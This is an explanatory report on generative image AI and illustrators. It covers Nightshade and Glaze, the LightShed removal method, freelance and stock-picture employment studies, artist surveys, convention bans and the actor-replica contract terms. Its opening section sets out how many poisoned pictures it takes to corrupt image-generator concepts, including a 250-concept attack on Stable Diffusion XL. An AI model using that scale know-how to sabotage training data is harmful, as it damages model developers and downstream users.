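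These numbers are small partly because the tests were small. Shan and colleagues found that the number of altered pictures needed rises in proportion to the number of clean pictures related to the concept, at about 2%. In the model they trained from scratch, each concept had about 2,260 related pictures on average, so 2% is 45. In the collection of 600 million, "dragon" and closely related words account for about 0.1%, or some 620,000 pictures. If the 2% rule held at that size, which the experiments did not test, spoiling "dragon" in a model trained from scratch on that collection would take about 12,500 altered pictures. A large group of illustrators might be able to supply that many, but one illustrator could not.

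The researchers also attacked 250 concepts at once, with 100 altered pictures for each, and Stable Diffusion XL got worse at everything, even drawing "a person". A measure of how far its pictures differ from real ones rose from 15.0 to 39.6, where random noise scores 49.4. But the attack used 25,000 altered pictures alongside 100,000 clean ones, so one picture in five was altered. A company that picks up altered files by accident would normally have a far smaller share.

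*New Nightshade Tool Makes Art Into Poison for Generative AI Image Engines* (2024) quotes the lab as saying it mainly wants to make training on unlicensed work more expensive, so that licensing becomes a realistic alternative, rather than to wreck generators. Shan and colleagues argue that artists need this because companies can ignore opt-outs and nobody can reliably detect when they do.

Nightshade solves one problem with opt-outs, because the alteration stays with the picture when somebody reposts it. But this means that a company that honours every opt-out may still collect an altered picture from a fan's page that has no notice, and so may a university lab copying the work under the EU's research exception. Both would suffer the same damage as a company that ignored the artist's wishes. Artists can reasonably reply that they have a right to alter their own pictures, but the deterrent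 would be fairer if trainers could tell which pictures to leave out.

### Protection that may not last

Researchers have since shown how to remove the protection that Glaze and Nightshade add. A team from Cambridge, Darmstadt and San Antonio presented one such method, LightShed, in 2025. TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025) says the two tools offer "only a false sense of protection". The University of Cambridge reports that people had downloaded them almost nine million times, and that the researchers published their findings to warn artists and encourage better defences.

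The Glaze Project had never promised permanent protection. In 2024 it answered an earlier paper by Hönig, Rando, Carlini and Tramèr, which it read as arguing that imperfect protection is worse than none. The project said that security is an ongoing contest, and that people still use virus scanners and spam filters even though attackers sometimes get past them. It said it would keep updating the tools, and that artists would alter their pictures again when necessary.

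Like a virus scanner, protection software can be updated against new attacks, but an update doesn't protect copies of a picture that people have already saved. An artist can put a newly protected version on her own website, but once a method of removal works on an older saved copy, that copy stays exposed. The makers acknowledge in their own paper that future techniques may expose pictures that were safe when the artist posted them.

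Whether imperfect protection is worse than none depends on what the artist would otherwise do. More than 95% of the artists in the lab's 2023 survey posted their work online, and many needed to so that clients could find them. An artist who has to post anyway loses only some time and a little visual quality by using Glaze. The critics' concern applies more to artists who had kept their best work offline and post it only because they trust Glaze, since they could end up worse off.

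The tools still make copying more work. Many people who imitate an illustrator are hobbyists who download 20 pictures and run a standard program, and some of them will move on to an easier target when the result looks wrong. A company with skilled engineers is much less likely to be put off. It is also unclear how well Glaze works against the generators of late 2026. Many of these accept a picture along with a written request and need no fine-tuning, whereas the main user study tested imitations made with fine-tuned models from 2022.

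Both tools remain free. The Glaze Project's *Glaze and Nightshade* offers version 2.2 of Glaze for Windows, which supports newer graphics cards. Artists who work on a phone or tablet can use WebGlaze, which alters their pictures on servers that the lab's research grants pay for. WebGlaze requires an invitation, which the lab gives free to any human artist who does not use generative AI.

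## Illustrators' lost work and the terms that artists have bargained for

Many illustrators who opt out of training or run their pictures through Glaze do so because they fear losing commissions. Since 2022 several groups of economists have tried to measure how much image generators have reduced paid work. Much of their evidence comes from websites where clients post short jobs and freelancers bid for them. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* notes that these sites have flexible contracts and detailed records, so a change in demand should show up there early.

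### Freelance jobs since 2022

Clients posted fewer jobs of many kinds after mid-2022, including some that AI barely affected, so a simple before-and-after count would overstate the effect of image generators. To account for this, *Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2024) compares graphic design and 3D modelling with data entry, audio services and video services, where image generators could do little at the time. It uses 1.2 million postings from July 2021 to July 2023 on a large, unnamed site.

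They measured postings per week in each country on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps mean equal percentage changes. After 20 July 2022, when the first of the well-known generators opened to the public, the average for image jobs fell by 0.34 and the average for the comparison jobs by 0.15:

$$(-0.34) - (-0.15) = -0.19, \qquad 1 - e^{-0.19} \approx 0.17$$

Postings for image work therefore ended up about 17% lower than if they had followed the same trend as the comparison jobs. The gap was already about 13% before ChatGPT came out that November, so ChatGPT cannot explain all of it. The version later published in the journal *Management Science*, also called *Who Is AI Replacing?*, has the same 17% figure.

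The true effect may be smaller. Demirci and colleagues repeated the calculation with three other statistical methods and describe the results as similar, but one method gave an effect of about 10% for the whole period, and its estimate of the effect before ChatGPT was not distinguishable from zero. With that method, graphic design still fell by about 17%, while 3D modelling hardly changed.

The 17% figure also gives small and large countries equal weight. According to the paper's summary of its data, the site had about 227 image jobs for every 100 comparison jobs before July 2022 and 224 afterwards, a fall of about 1%. Demirci and colleagues report that their result holds when they add the countries together, but the site's total number of image jobs seems to have held up better than the 17% figure suggests.

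As few as a quarter of the job postings on this site led to a hire, so some of the lost postings might never have become paid work.

*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) uses the work histories of about 81,000 freelancers on Upwork, one of the largest freelancing sites. After the image generators of 2022 came out, freelancers who sold design, image and art services got 2.1% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less than those in less affected occupations. The average freelancer in the study made about $200 a month on the site, so 5.2% is roughly $10.

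Hui and colleagues' estimate probably understates the loss, because they could see only profiles that were still active in April 2023 and so missed anyone who had given up. They also counted from April 2022, before the general public could use DALL·E 2 or Midjourney. But they could not see whether people made up the money elsewhere.

*"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023), another study of online freelancing, found no clear effect on image-related jobs and suggested that the generators of the time were not powerful enough to affect many of them. All three studies cover only 2023 or earlier, so they provide little evidence of what a client can do without an illustrator in 2026.

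The newest figures come from *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a joint report by OpenAI and Upwork. Art and illustration fell from 1.24% of the jobs posted on Upwork in the first half of 2025 to 1.10% in the first half of 2026. Graphic, editorial and presentation design fell proportionally less, from 10.61% to 10.47%, and video and animation rose from 8.60% to 9.98%.

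These figures are shares of Upwork's postings, so illustrators had more jobs to bid for than the year before if the total number of postings grew by more than about 13%. Art and illustration accounted for 5.9% of a sample of ChatGPT conversations, more than five times their share of Upwork's postings. Some of those users were probably making a picture they would once have paid for, but most would never have hired an illustrator. Both companies have an interest in finding that AI and freelancers can coexist, though the fall in illustration's share does not support that view.

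Pay data for the whole American economy show less damage. In the Association for Cultural Economics International's *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI*, the economist Christos Makridis summarises a 2026 paper in which he compared artistic occupations that AI could affect more with those it could affect less. He found no sharp fall in relative earnings, and unclear results for employment. But he ranked the occupations by how much of their work a language model could do, which works well for scriptwriters but poorly for illustrators, who compete mainly with image generators.

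### A marketplace that let generated pictures in

In December 2022 a large site that licenses ready-made stock pictures to businesses began to accept AI-generated ones if their sellers labelled them. It still barred them from certain subjects because of legal worries about pictures with brand names. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, used the barred subjects as their comparison group. This is a better comparison than the freelance studies had, because both groups contain the same product on the same site.

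Their newest estimates appear in the Ryan Institute's *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (2026), the announcement of a talk by Goldberg. Total sales rose 82%, but sales of pictures made without AI fell 28%. The number of artists selling such pictures fell 29%, and the number of new pictures they made fell 15%.

The estimates changed considerably between versions. In 2025 Goldberg and Lam had estimated that total sales rose by 39% and that the number of artists working without AI fell by about 23%. Both versions found changes in the same direction, so the direction is safer to rely on than the exact numbers.

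The site pays sellers a third of the net price of each licence and charges the same price for every picture, so income falls roughly in line with sales. With 28% fewer sales and 29% fewer artists, those who kept working without AI sold about as much each as before, on average. Most of the loss therefore seems to have fallen on people who stopped. Some of them may have switched to selling generated pictures, in which case they kept their income from the site.

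Buyers benefited from a selection of pictures that was between 28% and 35% more varied, by the 2025 estimates, and from a rise in the average quality of new pictures. The site did not change its prices. Buyers gained most in small, specialised subjects, but displacement was also greatest there, and generated pictures took over some of these subjects almost completely. Human-made pictures of people were displaced less. Sellers need a signed release from anyone recognisable in a picture, and Goldberg and Lam think this requirement may help photographers set their work apart.

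This is roughly the kind of evidence of market harm that the plaintiffs in *Kadrey v. Meta* failed to produce, though it concerns stock pictures rather than commissioned illustration.

*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) studies artists on Pixiv, who are closer to Sarah Andersen or Greg Rutkowski. Pixiv is a Japanese site with more than 100 million registered users who share anime- and manga-style drawings. In October 2022 the company behind NovelAI released a generator that was unusually good at this style, for as little as $10 a month. By November about 22% of the illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated, but only 4% of the comics, because the program could not keep a character's hair and clothes the same from one panel to the next.

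Kim and colleagues used the comic artists as their comparison group. Illustrators who did not use AI uploaded 10.1% fewer works after the launch, and those who linked to a page where they sold their work uploaded 14.3% fewer. Viewers also bookmarked each illustration less often. Illustrators who drew characters that AI users favoured, such as those from a popular game, reduced their uploads the most. The most exposed illustrators also began to draw a wider range of characters.

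Uploads don't measure income. Competition for viewers explains why the illustrators with the most AI competition cut back their uploads the most. Some artists may also have posted less because they feared that someone would train on their work, but that fear would apply to all illustrators, so it does not easily explain this pattern. The 10.1% figure may be too low, because comic artists faced some of the same competition.

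### What artists report losing

Surveys cover private commissions, which none of these sites record. The Society of Authors, whose members include illustrators, ran the most quoted British survey in January 2024. The European Writers' Council's *A third of translators and quarter of illustrators losing work to AI* (2024) reports that 26% of the illustrators had lost work to generative AI. According to downthetubes' *A third of translators and quarter of illustrators losing work to AI*, 37% said their work had lost value because of it. The Bookseller's *A third of translators report losing work to generative AI systems* counts 787 replies from all kinds of authors. The society has about 12,500 members, and people who had lost work had more reason to answer.

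Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Creative Industries Call for an AI Regulatory Framework* describes a January 2026 report by British creators' groups that contains the same percentages. These appear to be the 2024 figures repeated, so they are not evidence that losses have stayed level since then.

Newer surveys give widely different figures. The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI* reports a Freelance League of Japan survey in which about 12% of manga artists, illustrators and other creative workers had lost income to AI in the past year. A few months later, the newspaper Nikkei surveyed about 300 Japanese illustrators, designers and similar workers and found that 22% had lost income to AI, according to The Asia Business Daily's *22% of Japanese Creators Report Income Decline*. The respondents most often blamed a drop in orders from companies.

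Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026), in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, got much higher figures from 378 artists, most of them in North America. Generative AI had reduced the income of 54%, by their own account, and 61% said it had disrupted their employment or business. The researchers checked portfolios to confirm that the people they recruited online were artists. But they found most of them through one researcher's social media contacts, and told them the survey was about AI's effects on their work. Of the respondents, 99% disliked generative AI and 85% never used it at work.

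By contrast, DIGIT Lab's *Four in five designers (81%) say AI dulls creativity* (2026), a survey of British creative workers that also included writers and journalists, found that 94% used AI somewhere in their process. The two surveys' results differ too much for both to represent artists in general, and probably neither does.

| Survey | Who answered | Lost work or income to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Society of Authors, January 2024, in European Writers' Council | Illustrators among 787 authors | 26% had lost work |
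| Freelance League of Japan, early 2026, in The Decoder | Manga artists, illustrators and others | About 12% had lost income |
| Nikkei, spring 2026, in The Asia Business Daily | About 300 visual artists and designers | 22% had lost income |
| Jiang and colleagues, winter 2025–26 | 378 visual artists | 54% had lost income |

The Association of Photographers, a British trade body, heard from about 600 of its 3,000 members, and 58% said they had lost commissioned work to generative AI. Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work* puts the average claimed loss at about £34,900, up from £14,400 a year earlier. Yet the respondents' income rose by 10% over the same year, according to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026). The photographers may have replaced the lost jobs with better-paid ones, or different members may have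 answered each year. Either way, the claimed losses cannot be net losses for the group as a whole.

Surveys can also miss the worst cases, because people who have left illustration for another job are unlikely to fill in a questionnaire for illustrators. It is therefore hard to say whether surveys overstate or understate the losses overall. They consistently show that some illustrators have lost money, and the freelance and stock-picture data support this. The losses are probably real but uneven, and nobody has a reliable figure for illustrators' incomes in 2026.

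### Artists who use the tools

Some artists have gained from generators. Boston University's *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art* (2025) summarises research by Eric Zhou and Dokyun Lee, who found that artists who used text-to-image programs became considerably more productive, and that other artists sometimes rated their work more highly. The most original pictures became more original, but the average picture became less original.

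Whether an artist earns more by working faster depends on how much the fee falls. Suppose an illustrator charges $400 for a picture that takes her two days. If an image generator halves the time and the fee stays the same, she earns twice as much per day. If clients learn how fast she works and offer $200, she earns the same per day but has to find twice as many clients to fill her week.

*Where Does the Human End?* (2026), a five-year study of Chinese digital painters, reports that they valued AI's speed in 2023 and 2024, but that by 2025 some saw it as a reason for clients to pay them less. One said that people still in the industry were being offered half the old pay, and that employers expected them to make up the difference with AI. The Japanese freelancers who lost income also described shorter deadlines and lower fees.

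Artists may have little choice about using the tools once their competitors do. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a study of 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, found that 10 of the 11 who worked in design and media used generative AI. Thirteen of the 30 both used it and said it was replacing human work. Mostafizur Rahman, a graphic designer, said a logo used to take three to five days and AI could now make one in 15 minutes at most. Any benefit goes first to the client, who can get a logo the same day.

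Larger projects may help illustrators who have lost work. Chin and colleagues found that Upwork jobs involving AI had fixed budgets about 52% higher than other jobs in the same field, and that clients who hired by the hour for AI jobs bought about 41% more hours but offered an hourly rate only about 1.5% higher. Many of these jobs are in software or video, so the findings are more encouraging for an animator than for someone who paints book covers.

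Refusing AI can also attract clients. One illustrator told Jiang and colleagues that the spread of generated pictures had brought her more customers, and another had gained clients who hired her partly because she did not use AI. This may well be a good strategy for artists with a following, but it is less useful to those who make ordinary pictures for websites, whose clients care mainly about price.

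### Protests and bans

In December 2022, AI-generated pictures began to appear prominently on ArtStation, a site where game and film artists show their portfolios to employers. Artists protested by posting the same image, a crossed-out "AI", until it filled much of the front page. The site continued to accept generated pictures but added a "NoAI" tag that artists could use to opt their work out of AI training.

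In 2023 Paizo, which publishes the role-playing game Pathfinder, and Wizards of the Coast, which publishes Dungeons & Dragons, told their artists not to use generative AI. In January 2024 Wizards of the Coast denied that an advertisement for one of its card games contained AI-made parts, then admitted a few days later that it did. The parts had come from an outside supplier, which the ban on the company's own artists did not cover. Artists can also break such a rule without much thought, because ordinary editing programs now include generators.

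In January 2026, San Diego Comic-Con, one of the largest comics conventions, reversed its policy of accepting AI-generated work in its art show. Times of San Diego reports that since at least 2024 the show had accepted such work if the exhibitor labelled it and did not offer it for sale. Bleeding Cool's *After Two Years Of No-One Noticing, SDCC Changes Its A.I. Art Policy* adds that AI art was already banned from Artists' Alley, where artists sell directly to visitors. Graphic Policy's *San Diego Comic-Con Quietly Updates its Art Show AI Policy Reversing Course* (2026) reports that the reversal came less than a day after artists noticed the art show's rule and complained.

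Animation Magazine's *San Diego Comic-Con Bans AI from Art Show* (2026) reports that the art show's new rule bans work made "either partially or wholly" with AI and makes the show's coordinator the only judge of doubtful cases. GalaxyCon, DragonCon and Emerald City Comic Con had already made similar moves. 404 Media's *Comic-Con Bans AI Art After Artist Pushback* calls the reversal "a small victory for working artists", which seems right. The show already barred sales of generated work, so the ban protects artists' standing more than their income. It also costs the convention almost nothing, which helps explain why artists won so quickly.

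AI bans also burden honest artists, as photography contests have found. Several people in Jiang's survey feared false accusations, and one now records herself making most of her pieces as proof that she made them. About a third of the artists said their bosses or clients discouraged AI, a third said they encouraged it, and a third said they did neither. Those whose clients discouraged it were mostly freelancers, while encouragement came mainly from employers of permanent staff. One illustrator found publishers strict about AI and advertisers much less so. Publishers' bans may therefore protect some book illustrators while advertising work disappears.

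### Consent and pay for digital replicas

Actors have won much stronger terms than illustrators. Their American union, SAG-AFTRA, went on strike in 2023, partly over digital replicas, which are computer-made likenesses of a real performer's face, body or voice. According to the union, members then approved a contract with the film and television studios by 78% to 22%.

The 2023 contract requires a studio to get a performer's consent before it makes or uses a replica, and to give a reasonably specific description of the intended use. If the studio scans an actor during a job and uses the replica in the same film, it generally has to pay for the days the actor would have worked. To use the replica in another film, it must get consent again and negotiate a new fee. A studio that builds a replica from old footage, without the actor taking part, must also get consent and pay.

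Suppose a studio hires an actor for two days to play a soldier, scans him, and then puts his replica into battle scenes that would have taken him three more days. The contract requires the studio to tell him about the scenes, get his consent and pay him for all five days. Without his consent or extra pay, the scenes would be both a deepfake and three days of unpaid work. He needs both protections because he might refuse to appear in a torture scene at any price, but might be happy to appear in the battle if he is paid.

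The 2023 terms have gaps. A studio can ask for consent when it hires, and an unknown actor who refuses may not get the part. The contract exempts some uses that American free-speech law protects, such as satire and docudrama. It binds only the companies that signed it. If a stranger uses an actor's face in an advertisement, the actor has to rely on state laws about the use of a person's likeness, because the Take It Down Act covers only sexual images.

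The requirement to pay also gave studios a reason to avoid replicas of real people. A "synthetic performer" is a character that a generator invents without copying any particular actor, so there is nobody to ask or pay. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, said that replicas and synthetic performers can do nearly the same things and differ mainly in consent and pay, according to The Executive Brief's *SAG-AFTRA ratifies contract with 91.42% approval*.

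The four-year contract that members approved in 2026 is meant to close this gap, and Screen Daily reports that it also strengthens the protections for replicas. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*, the studios state that they do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it would bring "significant additional value" to the film. RedShark News describes this more strongly, as requiring producers to demonstrate that value, and says the union expects the clause, together with arbitration, to limit synthetic performers to a few unusual cases.

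The union may be too confident, because a statement of intention is weaker than a ban and the key phrase is vague. A studio may argue that saving money counts as value. The union has a good answer, since the clause, as TheWrap reports it, refers to value for the film and not for the producer's budget. But nobody will know how much protection the phrase gives until an arbitrator rules on a case.

Artists who draw have done less well than performers. SAG-AFTRA's television animation contracts, which members approved with 95.52% of the vote after the strike, contain strong protections on AI, according to the union's *Members Ratify TV/Theatrical, TV Animation Agreements*. But those contracts cover performers, such as voice actors. Storyboard artists and character designers at the big American studios belong to the Animation Guild, which reached its own agreement in late 2024. Under that agreement,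 studios must tell artists when they will have to use generative AI. Artists can ask to discuss alternatives, but the studio can still insist.

Part of the difference is that an actor's face identifies one person, so a contract can specify whose consent the studio needs. A generated storyboard may draw on thousands of artists' work without resembling any one artist's work closely enough to give that artist a claim.

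Freelance illustrators usually cannot bargain like this. In Jiang's survey, 38% of the artists worked in an industry with organised labour, but only 12% belonged to a union or similar body. American competition law generally treats self-employed people as separate businesses, so a court could see an agreement among illustrators on minimum fees or AI terms as price-fixing. Each illustrator has to negotiate alone, and can refuse a client who insists on AI only if she can afford to lose the job.
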